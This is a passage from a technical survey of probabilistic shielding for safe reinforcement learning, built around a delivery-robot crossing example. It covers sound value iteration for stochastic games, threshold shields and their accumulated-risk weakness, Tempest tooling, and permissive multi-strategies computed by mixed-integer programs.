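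Being able to wait at $s_0$ lowers the risk of crossing from 0.109 to 0.1, so a threshold of 0.1 now allows it. The risk falls because the definition of action risk assumes the safest possible play afterwards. Here that means braking if the vehicle advances and then waiting at $s_0$ forever, which a delivery robot is unlikely to do.

### Why games need more than merging

In an MDP, the program can remove the problem in advance by merging each end component into a single state. All the states in a component have the same risk because the only decision-maker can move freely among them. If that decision-maker is the agent, it can stay inside forever, so the merged state has risk 0 unless the component is itself unsafe. If it is an adversary, the merged state keeps only the actions that lead out, since staying inside never causes a crash. In a game, the states of one component can have different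 risks because each side may prevent the other from moving freely among them.

Kelmendi and colleagues show this with a small abstract game, which translates to the warehouse as follows. At a junction, the robot must enter aisle A or aisle B. In either aisle, a forklift can confront the robot or let it return to the junction. If confronted, the robot crashes with probability 0.1 in aisle A and 0.3 in aisle B, and otherwise reaches its goal. The junction and the two aisles form an end component. The robot should always choose aisle A, so the risk is 0.1 at the junction and in aisle A. The risk in aisle B is 0.3 because the forklift can confront the robot there. Merging the three states would give all of them a risk of 0.3, as if the forklift could always choose a confrontation in aisle B. That is three times the true risk at the junction.

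If the program had already established that aisle A was safer, it could delete the robot's option of entering aisle B and then merge the junction with aisle A. But in a larger model, the calculation must also find these two risks. If they are equal, their bounds may approach the same number forever without establishing whether one is lower.

The program can deflate before it knows which of the agent's actions are best. In each round, it uses the current lower bounds to guess which actions are not the best, temporarily ignores them, and looks for the end components that remain. It then lowers the upper bounds in each end component to the value of the adversary's best exit. In the warehouse example, the lower bounds after two rounds are 0.1 for aisle A and 0.3 for aisle B. The program ignores the way into aisle B, finds the loop between the junction and aisle A, and lowers both upper bounds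 from 1 to 0.1. A wrong guess can't make an upper bound too low, because the argument about the adversary's exits holds for every end component. As the lower bounds approach the true risks, the guesses become good enough for the upper bounds to converge as well.

In aisle A of the example, confronting the robot and letting it back out both have a value of 0.1, since the forklift can confront it next time. But a forklift that always lets the robot back out never causes a crash. As Křetínský and colleagues point out, it therefore isn't enough for the adversary to choose any action with the highest value. Its strategy must also avoid repeating the same cycle of states forever.

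### What the guarantee costs

Kelmendi and colleagues added their algorithm to PRISM-games and compared it with the tool's ordinary value iteration. They also tested a variant that updates only the states visited in simulated runs, where each side chooses the action that looks best under the current bounds. The table gives the times for an energy-management model and two sizes of a cloud-computing model.

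| Model | States | Components to deflate | Ordinary value iteration | With deflating | Guided by simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 62,245 | 1 | 8 s | 8 s | 17 s |
| Cloud, smaller | 8,842 | 4,421 | 3 s | 7 s | 15 s |
| Cloud, larger | 34,954 | 17,477 | 6 s | 59 s | 4 s |

Computing the upper bound adds almost no time when there are few end components. In the cloud models, deflating took more than 80% of the time because the program has to search for the components repeatedly. On the larger cloud model, the simulation-guided variant was fastest and visited only 570 of the 34,954 states. This saving is of limited use for a shield, because the variant is designed to give a precise answer at the starting state. States it hasn't visited keep an upper bound of 1, so a shield would have to treat them as certain crashes.

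Phalakarn, Takisaka and colleagues (2020), in *Widest Paths and Global Propagation in Bounded Value Iteration for Stochastic Games*, avoid the search for end components. Their program discards all of the agent's actions except those that look best under the lower bounds. It then labels each possible step from one state to another with the current upper bound of the action that can cause it, or the highest such bound if several actions can. The width of a path to a crash is the smallest label along it. A state's new upper bound is the width of the widest path from that state to a crash, if this is lower than the old bound. Going round a loop can't make a path wider. In the waiting example, only waiting remains at $s_0$, so there is no path from there to a crash and its upper bound falls to 0.

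On a cloud model with 139,402 states, the original deflating program took 19,721 seconds. A version that Phalakarn and colleagues had modified to avoid repeating the search unnecessarily took 62 seconds, so most of the original running time was due to the implementation rather than deflating itself. The widest-path program took 5 seconds. On an investor model with 807,521 states, the original program took 3,318 seconds and the widest-path program 736, while the modified version ran out of memory.

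### Sound value iteration

Deflating deals with loops that a run may never leave, but the bounds still converge slowly when a run takes a long time to leave a loop. With the spinning wheels in the puddle, for example, each round removes only 2% of the remaining gap between the bounds. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (Azeem, Kretinsky and Weininger, 2025) extends a faster method for such cases from MDPs to games.

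The method keeps track of two probabilities for each state. One, $\text{reach}_k(s)$, is the probability of a crash within $k$ steps, and the other, $\text{stay}_k(s)$, is the probability that the outcome is still open after $k$ steps. In the puddle, they are 0.01 and 0.98 after one step. A robot that is still stuck is back where it started, so its total risk is a geometric series:

$$0.01+0.98\times 0.01+0.98^2\times 0.01+\cdots=\frac{0.01}{1-0.98}=0.5 .$$

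With more than one undecided state, the program doesn't know which of them the run will be in after $k$ steps. If there are no decisions to make, it can use the lowest and highest values of the same fraction over all undecided states:

$$\text{reach}_k(s)+\text{stay}_k(s)\cdot\min_{t}\frac{\text{reach}_k(t)}{1-\text{stay}_k(t)}\;\le\; r(s)\;\le\;\text{reach}_k(s)+\text{stay}_k(s)\cdot\max_{t}\frac{\text{reach}_k(t)}{1-\text{stay}_k(t)} .$$

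For a chain with the same probabilities as the puddle, Azeem and colleagues report that bounded value iteration takes 682 iterations to reach a precision of $10^{-6}$, while the new method takes one. When players make decisions, the fraction alone can give a false bound because the best action may change as the bound moves, so the algorithm limits how far the bound can move in one step.

End components are harder to handle here because the probability of staying can be 1, which makes the fraction undefined, and because there is no separate upper bound for each state to deflate. The algorithm finds the adversary's best exit from a component, removes the state where that exit starts, and repeats this for any smaller components in what is left, until none remain. It then makes the adversary use these exits. If an update would raise a state's upper bound, the state keeps its old numbers for that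 round. Without this delay, the best exit can alternate between two states forever.

*Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2024) reports iteration counts but no runtimes. A three-state game needed 685 iterations with bounded value iteration and 2 with the new method. In the extended version's tests of a prototype on 40 games, the new method needed fewer iterations in 10, bounded value iteration needed fewer in 10, and they tied in 20. The new method did best on a model with many slow loops, and the difference grew with the size of the model. On the cloud model, bounded value iteration needed fewer iterations. The two methods do different amounts of work per iteration, so these counts don't show which would finish first. Azeem and colleagues present the new method as a way to understand loops in games and possibly improve bounded value iteration, rather than as a faster tool.

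### Strategy iteration and quadratic programming

*Strategy iteration* improves a strategy for the adversary instead of a set of numbers. It fixes the adversary's strategy, which turns the game into an MDP, and computes the agent's best response. It then switches the adversary to the most harmful action in each state, given the risks just computed, and repeats both steps until the strategy stops changing.

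At the crossing, the method can start with a vehicle that always yields. The robot's best response gives a risk of 0.01 at $s_0$ and 0.109 at $s_1$. Since yielding leads to a risk of only 0.02, the vehicle switches to advancing. Solving the MDP again gives the same risks at $s_0$ and $s_1$, so the vehicle does not switch again and the result is exact after two rounds. Křetínský and colleagues warn that in games with end components, the starting strategy must not keep the run in a loop, or the method may settle on a wrong answer.

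Strategy iteration has to solve a whole MDP in every round. Phalakarn and Hasuo (2026), in *Value Iteration for Stochastic Parity Games*, identify this as its main drawback and give the first bounded value iteration for more general requirements, such as visiting a charging station again and again. According to Azeem, Evangelidis and colleagues (2022), strategy iteration is mostly used for exact answers. They also combine it with value iteration, which quickly produces a guess at the best strategies. A step of strategy iteration then corrects the guess if it is wrong.

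*Quadratic programming* turns the whole game into one optimisation problem. For the crossing, with unknowns $x_0$, $y$ and $x_1$ for the risks at $s_0$, $v$ and $s_1$, it is

$$\text{minimise}\quad (0.01-x_0)(y-x_0)+(y-0.02)(y-x_1)+(0.1+0.9x_0-x_1)(0.3-x_1),$$

where the constraints require every bracket to be at least 0. Each product is 0 exactly when the state's risk equals that of one of its two actions. The whole sum is therefore 0 exactly when all the risk equations hold.

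The original method works only on games in a special form, with at most two actions per state, no end components, and only probabilities of 0, 1/2 and 1. To produce a crash probability of 0.01, one could toss a fair coin seven times and let 1 of the 128 equally likely outcomes lead to a crash, 99 to the goal and 28 to another seven tosses. Such conversions enlarge the model considerably. Křetínský and colleagues found a version that doesn't need the special form, but their encoding can grow exponentially with the size of the game.

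### Upper bounds that pass a one-step test

A safe shield doesn't need the exact risks. Suppose someone proposes a number $u(s)$ between 0 and 1 for every state, with $u(s)=1$ at the unsafe ones. The proposal passes the test if

$$\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,u(s')\;\le\;u(s)$$

holds for at least one action in every safe state where the agent moves, and for all actions in every safe state where the adversary moves. In other words, one round of value iteration wouldn't raise any of the numbers. Such a $u$ is an *inductive upper bound*, and it is never below the true risk. The proof compares it with value iteration from below. The starting values are no higher than $u$. If the values in one round are no higher than $u$, then neither are those in the next, because larger inputs to the equations can't give smaller results and one round applied to $u$ doesn't raise it. The true risks are the limit of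 these values, so they can't exceed $u$ either.

For the original crossing, without waiting, suppose we guess a risk of 0.05 at $s_0$ and 0.15 at both $v$ and $s_1$. At $s_0$, going around has risk 0.01, which is below 0.05. At $v$, yielding gives 0.02 and advancing gives 0.15, neither above 0.15. At $s_1$, braking gives $0.1+0.9\times 0.05=0.145$, which is also below 0.15. The guess passes all three checks, which proves that the risk at $s_0$ is at most 0.05 without solving for it. The unfinished values from round 2 of value iteration fail at $s_1$, where braking gives 0.109, which is above the value of 0.1.

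Azeem, Evangelidis and colleagues base *optimistic value iteration* on this test. The algorithm runs ordinary value iteration until the changes are small, raises all the nonzero results slightly, and tests whether the raised values are upper bounds. In the crossing example, suppose it stops after round 3 and adds 0.01, which gives 0.02 at $s_0$, 0.11 at $v$ and 0.119 at $s_1$. The test fails at $v$ because advancing leads to $s_1$, whose value of 0.119 is higher than 0.11. Applying the equations once to these values gives 0.01, 0.119 and 0.118, which pass. For games with end components, the algorithm combines the test with deflating.

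The same inequality defines a shield that allows, in each state $s$, exactly those actions for which the average of $u$ over the next states is at most $u(s)$. The test guarantees at least one such action in every state. No allowed action or move by the adversary can then raise the expected value of $u$, so it never exceeds its starting value $u(s_0)$. Since $u=1$ after a crash, the probability that the robot has crashed by any given time is at most $u(s_0)$. With the guess above, the shield allows going around at $s_0$ and braking at $s_1$, and the robot crashes with probability at most 0.05, whatever the vehicle does.

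Any inductive upper bound is also safe for a shield that compares single actions with a threshold, because the shield blocks every action whose true risk exceeds the threshold. This includes the bounds that got stuck when the robot could wait, 0.01 at $s_0$ and 0.109 at both $v$ and $s_1$, even though bounded value iteration never finishes in that case. With a threshold of 0.1, a shield using these bounds blocks crossing unnecessarily, since the true risk of crossing in that version is exactly 0.1 and doesn't exceed the threshold.

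## Blocking actions by a risk threshold

A model checker first computes the risk of every action in every state. The engineer then chooses the largest risk an action may carry, and the simplest shield blocks every action above that limit. The slow computation happens once, before the agent starts, so at each step the shield only looks up the current state's risks in a table.

### Absolute and relative thresholds

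An *absolute threshold* $t$ allows action $a$ in state $s$ if $r(s,a)\le t$. With $t=0.05$, the robot at the crossing may go around, which has risk 0.01, but may not cross, which has risk 0.109.

A *relative threshold* compares each action with the safest one in the same state. It uses an action's *safety*, $1-r(s,a)$, and a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The shield allows the action if

$$1-r(s,a)\;\ge\;\lambda\,\bigl(1-r(s)\bigr).$$

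At $s_0$, going around has safety 0.99 and crossing has safety 0.891. With a factor of 0.95, an action needs a safety of at least $0.95\times 0.99=0.9405$, so the shield blocks crossing. With a factor of 0.85, the minimum is 0.8415 and the shield allows crossing. At $s_1$, braking is the safest action, and the shield blocks accelerating under either factor because its safety is only 0.7.

| Action | Risk | $t=0.05$ | $t=0.11$ | $\lambda=0.95$ | $\lambda=0.85$ |
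|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go around | 0.01 | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Cross | 0.109 | blocked | allowed | blocked | allowed |
| Brake | 0.109 | blocked | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Accelerate | 0.3 | blocked | blocked | blocked | blocked |

With $t=0.05$, no action at $s_1$ passes. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that this can't happen with a relative threshold, because the safest action always passes. Jansen and colleagues prefer relative thresholds because in some states every action is dangerous, and the shield should still favour the least dangerous one.

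A disadvantage of a relative threshold is that it tolerates more risk than an absolute one. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) compares the two in a state where the best action has safety 0.75. An absolute threshold of 0.6 allows actions with safety between 0.6 and 0.75, while a relative threshold with factor 0.6 allows actions with safety as low as 0.45. A relative threshold also lets an agent already at high risk increase that risk further. If the safest action has risk 0.5, a factor of 0.9 allows actions with risk up to 0.55.

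Jansen and colleagues' own rule from 2020 compares risks instead of safeties. It allows an action if $\delta\cdot r(s,a)\le r(s)$, so $\delta=0.2$ allows at most five times the smallest risk. At the crossing, the rule blocks crossing, whose risk of 0.109 is about eleven times that of going around. It allows accelerating, which has a higher risk of 0.3, because that is less than three times the risk of braking. If the safest action has no risk, the rule blocks every action that has any. Heck and colleagues found this in all their test models, where the rule behaved exactly like a classical shield.

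### When no action qualifies

Even if the shield allows only acceptable actions, the agent can reach a state where no action is acceptable. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of sending a robot into a skid that ends in a crash half the time, and is otherwise harmless. Its risk is $0.1\times 0.5=0.05$, so a threshold of 0.05 allows it. But if the robot skids, its risk of crashing rises to 0.5, and every available action exceeds the threshold.

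The shield then needs a fallback. Pranger and Könighofer call such states dangerous and allow only the actions with the lowest risk. At $s_1$ with a threshold of 0.05, the only allowed action is braking. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) also mentions a fixed emergency action, such as landing a drone.

Some shields leave the agent more choice. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) allows every action whose risk is within a margin $\kappa$ of the lowest. At $s_1$, the risks of braking and accelerating differ by 0.191, so a margin of 0.05 allows only braking, but a margin of 0.2 allows both. A large margin can therefore remove the shield's protection in the states that need it most.

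### Masks and replaced actions in training

A pre-shield passes its list of allowed actions to the learning algorithm as a *mask*, a row of yes-or-no values with one entry per action. Könighofer and colleagues note that masked versions exist for several common algorithms, including deep Q-learning and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The agent itself chooses among the allowed actions, so the action it records is the one that was taken.

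With a post-shield, the executed action may differ from the one the policy proposed. If a robot's policy proposes crossing and the shield makes the robot go around, an algorithm that credits the proposed action can learn that crossing works well. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the executed action. The algorithm then links the effects to the action that caused them, but the policy did not choose that action. An algorithm such as PPO, which assumes that its data come from the current policy, can therefore still learn a biased estimate.

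Replacing actions can also cause *action aliasing*, where a shield maps several unsafe actions to the same safe one. If the shield brakes whether the learner proposes to accelerate gently or violently, the learner gets no evidence about which proposal was closer to acceptable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) studies this for shields that choose the closest safe action. Aliasing does more harm when the algorithm treats the shield as part of the policy and computes gradients through it than when it treats the shield as part of the environment.

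Post-shields can still be a good choice despite these problems. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared masking unsafe actions, replacing them, and moving them to the closest safe action, using five learning algorithms on two control tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor. Replacement did best on average, and a penalty for each intervention improved training further. The shields in the study enforced absolute safety, so the ranking may differ for shields that tolerate some risk.

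A fixed shield doesn't prevent learning from converging. Könighofer and colleagues explain that the shield and an MDP environment together form another MDP, so an algorithm that converges on every MDP also converges on this one. This argument doesn't apply if the shield changes during training.

### Tempest and its query language

Tempest takes a game in the PRISM-games language and a query that describes the shield. For the crossing, two such queries are

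```
<PreSafety, gamma=0.9>    <<robot>> Pmax=? [ G<=14 !"crash" ]
<PostSafety, lambda=0.95> <<robot>> Pmax=? [ G<=14 !"crash" ]
```

`G<=14` means "at each of the next 14 steps", and `!` means "not", so Tempest computes the highest probability of avoiding a crash for 14 steps. The keyword `gamma` sets an absolute threshold, and `lambda` sets a relative one. Both apply to safety, so `gamma=0.9` corresponds to a risk threshold of 0.1. At $s_0$, the pre-shield lists only going around, which has a safety of 0.99. The post-shield's table pairs each proposed action with the one to execute. If the post-shield replaces blocked actions with the safest action, the entry for crossing is "go around".

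Pranger and colleagues' 2021 warehouse experiment used floor plans with 2 to 20 rows of three shelves, which gave games with 5,184 to 186,624 states. The shields looked 14 steps ahead and used a relative factor of 0.9. Pre-shields and post-shields took the same time to compute, as one would expect, since both need the same safety values. PRISM-games could produce comparable safe controllers after some remodelling, but took longer. The experiment measured only computing time, not how many collisions the shields would have prevented.

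### TempestPy and MiniGridSafe

Users of the original Tempest had to read its output table into their learning software themselves. TempestPy automates this for environments that follow Gymnasium, a standard Python interface for reinforcement learning. In its notation, a shield for the crossing looks like this:

```
factory = ShieldFactory(
    model="crossing.prism",
    property='<<robot>> Pmin=? [ F "crash" ]',
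)
shield = factory.build(ShieldConfig(threshold=0.05))
```

The factory computes and stores the risks, and the last line applies the threshold. An engineer can therefore try several thresholds without solving the game again. A *wrapper* between the agent and the environment then either passes a mask to the learning algorithm or replaces unsafe actions. The user can choose to replace them with a fixed action, the safest action, or the allowed action that the agent currently rates highest.

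Pranger and Könighofer also provide MiniGridSafe, a collection of small grid worlds in which the agent may slip, repeat an action by accident, or meet other moving characters. The software generates the PRISM model of each world automatically, which removes the risk that the model differs from the simulated environment. If other characters are present, the model is a game in which they may make any move available to them, even if the simulated characters follow a script.

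For games, Tempest now uses an algorithm based on a later version of Kelmendi and colleagues' work on bounded value iteration. TempestPy selects sound algorithms by default for both MDPs and games, so the shield avoids the early-stopping error that could make the risk of crossing appear to be 0.1.

### Experiments with threshold shields

The first probabilistic shields had to protect Pac-Man from ghosts, whose behaviour Jansen and colleagues had modelled as random. The shield looked ten steps ahead. The authors trained agents for 300 games in mazes of increasing size, with these results during training:

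| Maze | Ghosts | Games won, unshielded | Games won, shielded | Mean score, unshielded | Mean score, shielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% | −360 | 535 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% | −196 | 254 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% | −221 | −41 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% | −129 | 340 |

In the largest maze, the shielded agent survived long enough to collect many points but never finished. With three or four ghosts, ten steps of lookahead were too few to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded. In a second test, a forklift had to deliver packages in a warehouse. Shielding its decisions at the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the share of successful runs from 16% to 71%.

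Könighofer and colleagues later tested how much risk a shield should allow. Their drone had to deliver a parcel without hitting a building, while wind pushed it off course with a probability of 5%. The shields looked 20 steps ahead and used thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes. But the agents with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded agent and the agent with a threshold of 0, which had to take a long detour around the buildings.

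Pranger and Könighofer's slippery-cliff experiment tested shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. The agent gained 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for sliding into lava. In averages over five runs per setting, both shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and had only a few accidents. The unshielded agent eventually earned reasonable rewards but kept sliding into the lava throughout training.

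The experiment with the patrolling opponent used a threshold of 0 and again had five runs per setting. The agent lost 1 point for getting caught and 0.01 points for each step. Only the shielded agent learned to avoid the opponent.

In all these experiments, the agent also had an incentive to avoid accidents, because they reduced its reward or ended the game. The experiments show that a threshold shield can help such an agent, but a safety guarantee must also hold for agents with no such incentive.

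### How allowed risks add up

Suppose the shield at the crossing has an absolute threshold of 0.11. It allows crossing and braking, which both have a risk of 0.109. An agent could cross every time it stands at $s_0$ and brake every time it stands at $s_1$. If the vehicle always advances, each round ends in a crash with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns the robot to $s_0$. The probability of a crash within $n$ rounds is

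$$1-0.9^n,$$

which is 0.41 after five rounds, 0.65 after ten and 0.88 after twenty. It tends to 1, although the shield has never allowed an action with a risk above 0.11.

The computed risks are all correct. The risk of 0.109 for crossing is calculated on the assumption that the robot will go around after braking, but this agent crosses again. The shield then repeats the calculation with the same assumption, and its table does not record that the agent has already taken the risk several times.

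One can follow the risk through the run. At $s_0$, an agent that plays safely has a risk of 0.01. Crossing raises this to 0.109, an increase of 0.099. Braking adds nothing, because it is the safest action at $s_1$. The agent starts its second crossing with probability 0.9, its third with probability $0.9^2$, and so on. The total risk is therefore

$$0.01+0.099\,(1+0.9+0.9^2+\cdots)=0.01+\frac{0.099}{0.1}=1.$$

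In general, an action adds $r(s,a)-r(s)$ to the risk. A threshold limits the size of each addition but not the number of additions. If the agent makes at most $N$ decisions and the fallback allows only the safest actions, the total risk is at most $r(s_0)+N\,t$. To keep this bound at 0.05 over 1,000 decisions, the threshold must be 0.00005, even if the starting state has no risk. A relative threshold has the same weakness, since each action can add up to $1-\lambda$. A factor of 0.85 allows the same endless crossing and braking.

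Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge the problem with an example. An agent makes four decisions, each between a safe action and one that fails with probability 0.1. The probability that the whole run fails must be at most 0.1, so the agent may take the risky action only once. A threshold shield allows it every time, because the agent could always choose the safe action afterwards. An agent that takes the risky action all four times fails with probability $1-0.9^4\approx 0.34$.

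They nevertheless defend this design because a shield that remembered earlier risks would restrict an agent for dangers it had already escaped, and because such shields tend to be cautious and hard to compute. However, the requirement covers all possible runs, including those in which the agent did not survive. If the shield gives every survivor a fresh allowance of risk, the share of runs that crash keeps growing, even though the risks a survivor has already taken can no longer hurt it.

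Jansen and colleagues had already warned in 2020 that a series of bad choices could make a violation likely. They considered computing each action's risk as if the agent would act as dangerously as possible afterwards. At the crossing, both crossing and braking would have a risk of 1, because the agent might repeat them forever. Accelerating would keep its risk of 0.3, so the shield would rate it as safer than braking. They note that such a shield can be too restrictive and may leave no action allowed.

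Heck and colleagues measured how far the failure probability over a whole run can exceed its bound under a threshold shield. In a power-management model with a bound of 0.01, a shield that limited the risk each action could add left the failure probability at 0.479, the same as without a shield. Shields with a risk budget avoid this by tracking the risk already taken.

### Why a short lookahead doesn't help

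Many threshold shields compute the risk over a fixed number of future steps because an unbounded calculation is useless for a robot that runs indefinitely. Jansen and colleagues give the further reason that errors in a learned model grow with the number of steps.

A shield that looks 20 steps ahead at every step limits the risk over each 20-step window, as calculated at the window's start, but not over the whole run. Suppose a robot faces an unavoidable crash risk of 0.001 per step. Its risk over 20 steps is about 0.02, so a shield with a threshold of 0.05 never blocks an action. After 1,000 steps, the probability that the robot has crashed is 0.63.

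A finite horizon also doesn't stop an agent from repeatedly taking avoidable risks. At the crossing, the 14-step risks equal the unbounded ones, so a threshold of 0.11 again allows the robot to cross and brake forever. Counting down the steps of a run instead of renewing the horizon wouldn't be enough either, since Könighofer and colleagues' example fails within a run of only four decisions.

Recent papers acknowledge this limitation. Brorholt and colleagues write that their shield keeps no memory so that it is easier to compute, and that it therefore ignores accumulated risk. The shield in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise allows an action if the agent can still meet the threshold "when ignoring past risk".

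### Why a threshold of zero is different

With an unbounded horizon, a threshold of 0 keeps the risk of the whole run at 0, provided the starting state has risk 0. An action's risk is an average over its possible outcomes, so it is 0 only if every outcome has risk 0. Even the adversary's most harmful move must then have risk 0. This makes the shield a classical one, with the states of risk 0 as its winning region, and the run stays in those states however long it lasts.

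At the crossing, no action has risk 0, so the shield has to use its fallback from the start and allows only going around. The total risk is then 0.01, the lowest possible value.

A threshold of 0 loses this advantage if the lookahead is too short. With a lookahead of one step, crossing appears risk-free but going around does not, so the shield forces the robot to cross. If the vehicle advances, neither action at $s_1$ has risk 0, so the fallback makes the robot brake and the cycle starts again. Against a vehicle that always advances, this shield makes the robot crash with probability 1.

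### What the shield enforces

Pranger and Könighofer write that a shield from the sound game algorithms "provably enforces the specified safety threshold regardless of environment behaviour". This is correct if the threshold limits the risk of taking a single action and then playing as safely as possible, in a state where at least one action meets the threshold. The shield does not guarantee that the probability of an accident over a whole run stays within the threshold.

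The sound algorithms don't close this gap, because they only ensure that the table contains correct risks or safe upper bounds, and the agent at the crossing exploits a table whose entries are already exact. The experiments are also inconclusive. The test with the patrolling opponent used a threshold of 0, where both readings agree. In the slippery-cliff test, a few accidents over many training episodes would be consistent with a real limit of 0.01 or 0.001 per run, or with no such limit.

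A user who reads `threshold=0.11` as a limit on accidents per run could therefore deploy a robot that keeps crossing and braking until it crashes, while the shield allows every action.

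## Computing a set of allowed actions that is safe as a whole

A threshold shield rates each action as if the agent will play safely afterwards, but then lets it take riskier actions. One can avoid this mismatch by choosing the allowed actions for all states together, assuming that the agent will use them in the worst possible way. Dräger, Forejt and colleagues developed this approach for turn-based stochastic games in *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2015) and added it to PRISM-games.

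### Multi-strategies

A *multi-strategy* $\theta$ gives each state $s$ in which the agent moves a non-empty set $\theta(s)$ of allowed actions. A policy *complies* with the multi-strategy if it only picks allowed actions. The multi-strategy is *sound* for a requirement if every compliant policy meets the requirement against every adversary. For a limit $p$ on the probability of reaching an unsafe state, this means

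$$\max_{\pi \text{ complies with } \theta}\;\max_{\sigma}\;\Pr\nolimits^{\pi,\sigma}_{s_0}(\text{the run ever reaches } U)\;\le\; p .$$

The left-hand side is the total risk of a pre-shield that uses $\theta$ as its table. Heck and colleagues note that, for agents that don't randomise, a pre-shield without memory is essentially the same as a multi-strategy.

A given table is easy to check. For the check, the agent and the adversary both maximise the risk, so they can be merged into a single decision-maker and the game becomes an MDP. In an MDP, some policy without memory or randomness reaches the highest risk. A table that meets the limit for all such policies therefore also meets it for an agent that randomises or changes its policy during a run, as a learning agent does.

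At the crossing, the robot has three possible sets of actions in each of its two states, which makes nine tables. Their total risks are:

| Allowed at $s_0$ | Only brake at $s_1$ | Only accelerate at $s_1$ | Both at $s_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only go around | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Only cross | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |

With a limit of 0.11, the robot may only go around. With a limit of 0.3, the table can allow both actions at $s_0$, as long as it allows only accelerating at $s_1$.

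The table bans braking, which has an action risk of 0.109, but keeps accelerating, which has one of 0.3, because the figure for braking assumes that the robot goes around afterwards. If a table allows both braking and crossing, the robot can instead alternate between them endlessly, as it does to defeat a threshold shield. Accelerating ends the encounter, either in a crash or at the goal, so the robot takes the 30% risk only once. No threshold shield can produce this table, because any threshold that allows accelerating also allows braking.

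### Choosing among safe tables

A classical shield can allow every safe action, because two safe tables remain safe when combined. This is no longer true when some risk is acceptable. With a risk limit of 0.3, one table can allow the robot to go around and brake, and another can allow it to cross and accelerate, but a table that allows all four actions has a total risk of 1.

Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2015), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs*, show how quickly the number of such conflicts grows. Suppose a run has 40 steps, each with a cautious action that halves the probability of ending in the bad state and a reckless one that doesn't. With a limit of $2^{-21}$, any combination of up to 19 reckless actions is acceptable, but 20 are too many. A list of the smallest forbidden combinations would have about 138 billion entries. A practical method therefore has to choose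 one safe table, which requires a way to compare safe tables.

Dräger and colleagues use *penalties*. The engineer gives each action in each state a number $\psi(s,a)$ that measures how undesirable it is to disallow it. A *static* penalty adds up these numbers over all disallowed actions in the model. A *dynamic* penalty is the expected sum over a run, where a disallowed action counts each time the run visits that action's state. It is computed for the compliant policy and the adversary that make the sum largest. Restrictions in rarely visited states therefore add little to the dynamic penalty.

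The choice of penalties matters even at the crossing. If every action has penalty 1 and the limit is 0.3, the table that disallows only braking ties with the table that disallows only crossing, each with a static penalty of 1. Dynamic penalties give the same tie. An engineer who wants the robot to be able to cross must give crossing a higher penalty, such as 2.

The table without crossing does so well under static penalties partly because it allows both actions at $s_1$, a state that the robot can no longer reach. Junges and colleagues had the same problem in their experiments, where tables that looked highly permissive often confined the agent to a small part of the model. This happens because a solver can allow every action in states that no run reaches. They suggest counting only reachable states, but their attempts to guide the solver towards such a count slowed it down drastically.

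### The integer program

A *mixed-integer linear program* minimises a linear expression under linear constraints, where some unknowns must be whole numbers. Here, $y_{s,a}$ is 1 if the table allows action $a$ in state $s$ and 0 if it doesn't. The real number $x_s$, between 0 and 1, is an upper bound on the total risk from state $s$. With static penalties, the program for a risk limit $p$ is

$$\begin{aligned}
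\text{minimise}\quad & \sum_{s,a}\psi(s,a)\,(1-y_{s,a})\\
\text{subject to}\quad & x_{s_0}\le p, \qquad x_s = 1 \ \text{ in unsafe states},\\
& \textstyle\sum_a y_{s,a}\ge 1 && \text{where the agent moves},\\
& x_s \ge \textstyle\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,x_{s'}-(1-y_{s,a}) && \text{where the agent moves, for every } a,\\
& x_s \ge \textstyle\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,x_{s'} && \text{where the adversary moves, for every } a.
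\end{aligned}$$

The third line ensures that the agent always has an allowed action. In the fourth line, the term $1-y_{s,a}$ is 0 if the table allows the action. If the table disallows it, the right-hand side is at most 0 and the constraint has no effect. The numbers $x_s$ thus form an inductive upper bound, but the one-step test must hold for every allowed action instead of just one per state.

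At the crossing, a table that allows crossing and braking leads to the chain

$$x_{s_0}\;\ge\; x_v\;\ge\; x_{s_1}\;\ge\; 0.1+0.9\,x_{s_0},$$

which forces $x_{s_0}=1$. If the table allows accelerating instead of braking, the chain ends in 0.3.

For dynamic penalties, the program also needs an unknown for the expected penalty from each state. It computes the expected penalty in the same way as the risk and minimises the value at $s_0$. The expected penalty can be infinite if a run keeps returning to a state with a disallowed action.

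Loops don't cause problems for an upper limit on risk, because an inductive upper bound is never below the true risk. They can cause problems for lower limits, which Dräger and colleagues wrote their program for. Suppose the robot can also wait at $s_0$ and must reach the goal with probability at least 0.7. The inequalities are now reversed, and waiting gives $x_{s_0}\le x_{s_0}$, which always holds. A table that allows both going around and waiting could then pass with $x_{s_0}=0.99$, although a robot that waits forever never reaches the goal.

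To prevent this, their program gives each state a rank. In every state with a positive $x_s$, extra yes-or-no variables select one possible successor for each allowed action. Until the run reaches the goal, this successor must have a lower rank than the current state. Waiting in $s_0$ leads only back to $s_0$, which can't rank below itself. Setting $x_{s_0}$ to 0 would violate the requirement, so the solver must disallow waiting.

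### Tables that allow actions at random

The tables so far are *deterministic*, so each state has one fixed set of allowed actions. A *randomised* multi-strategy draws the set at random on each visit to a state. Dräger and colleagues prove that randomised multi-strategies are strictly more powerful, meaning they can meet the same requirement with a lower penalty.

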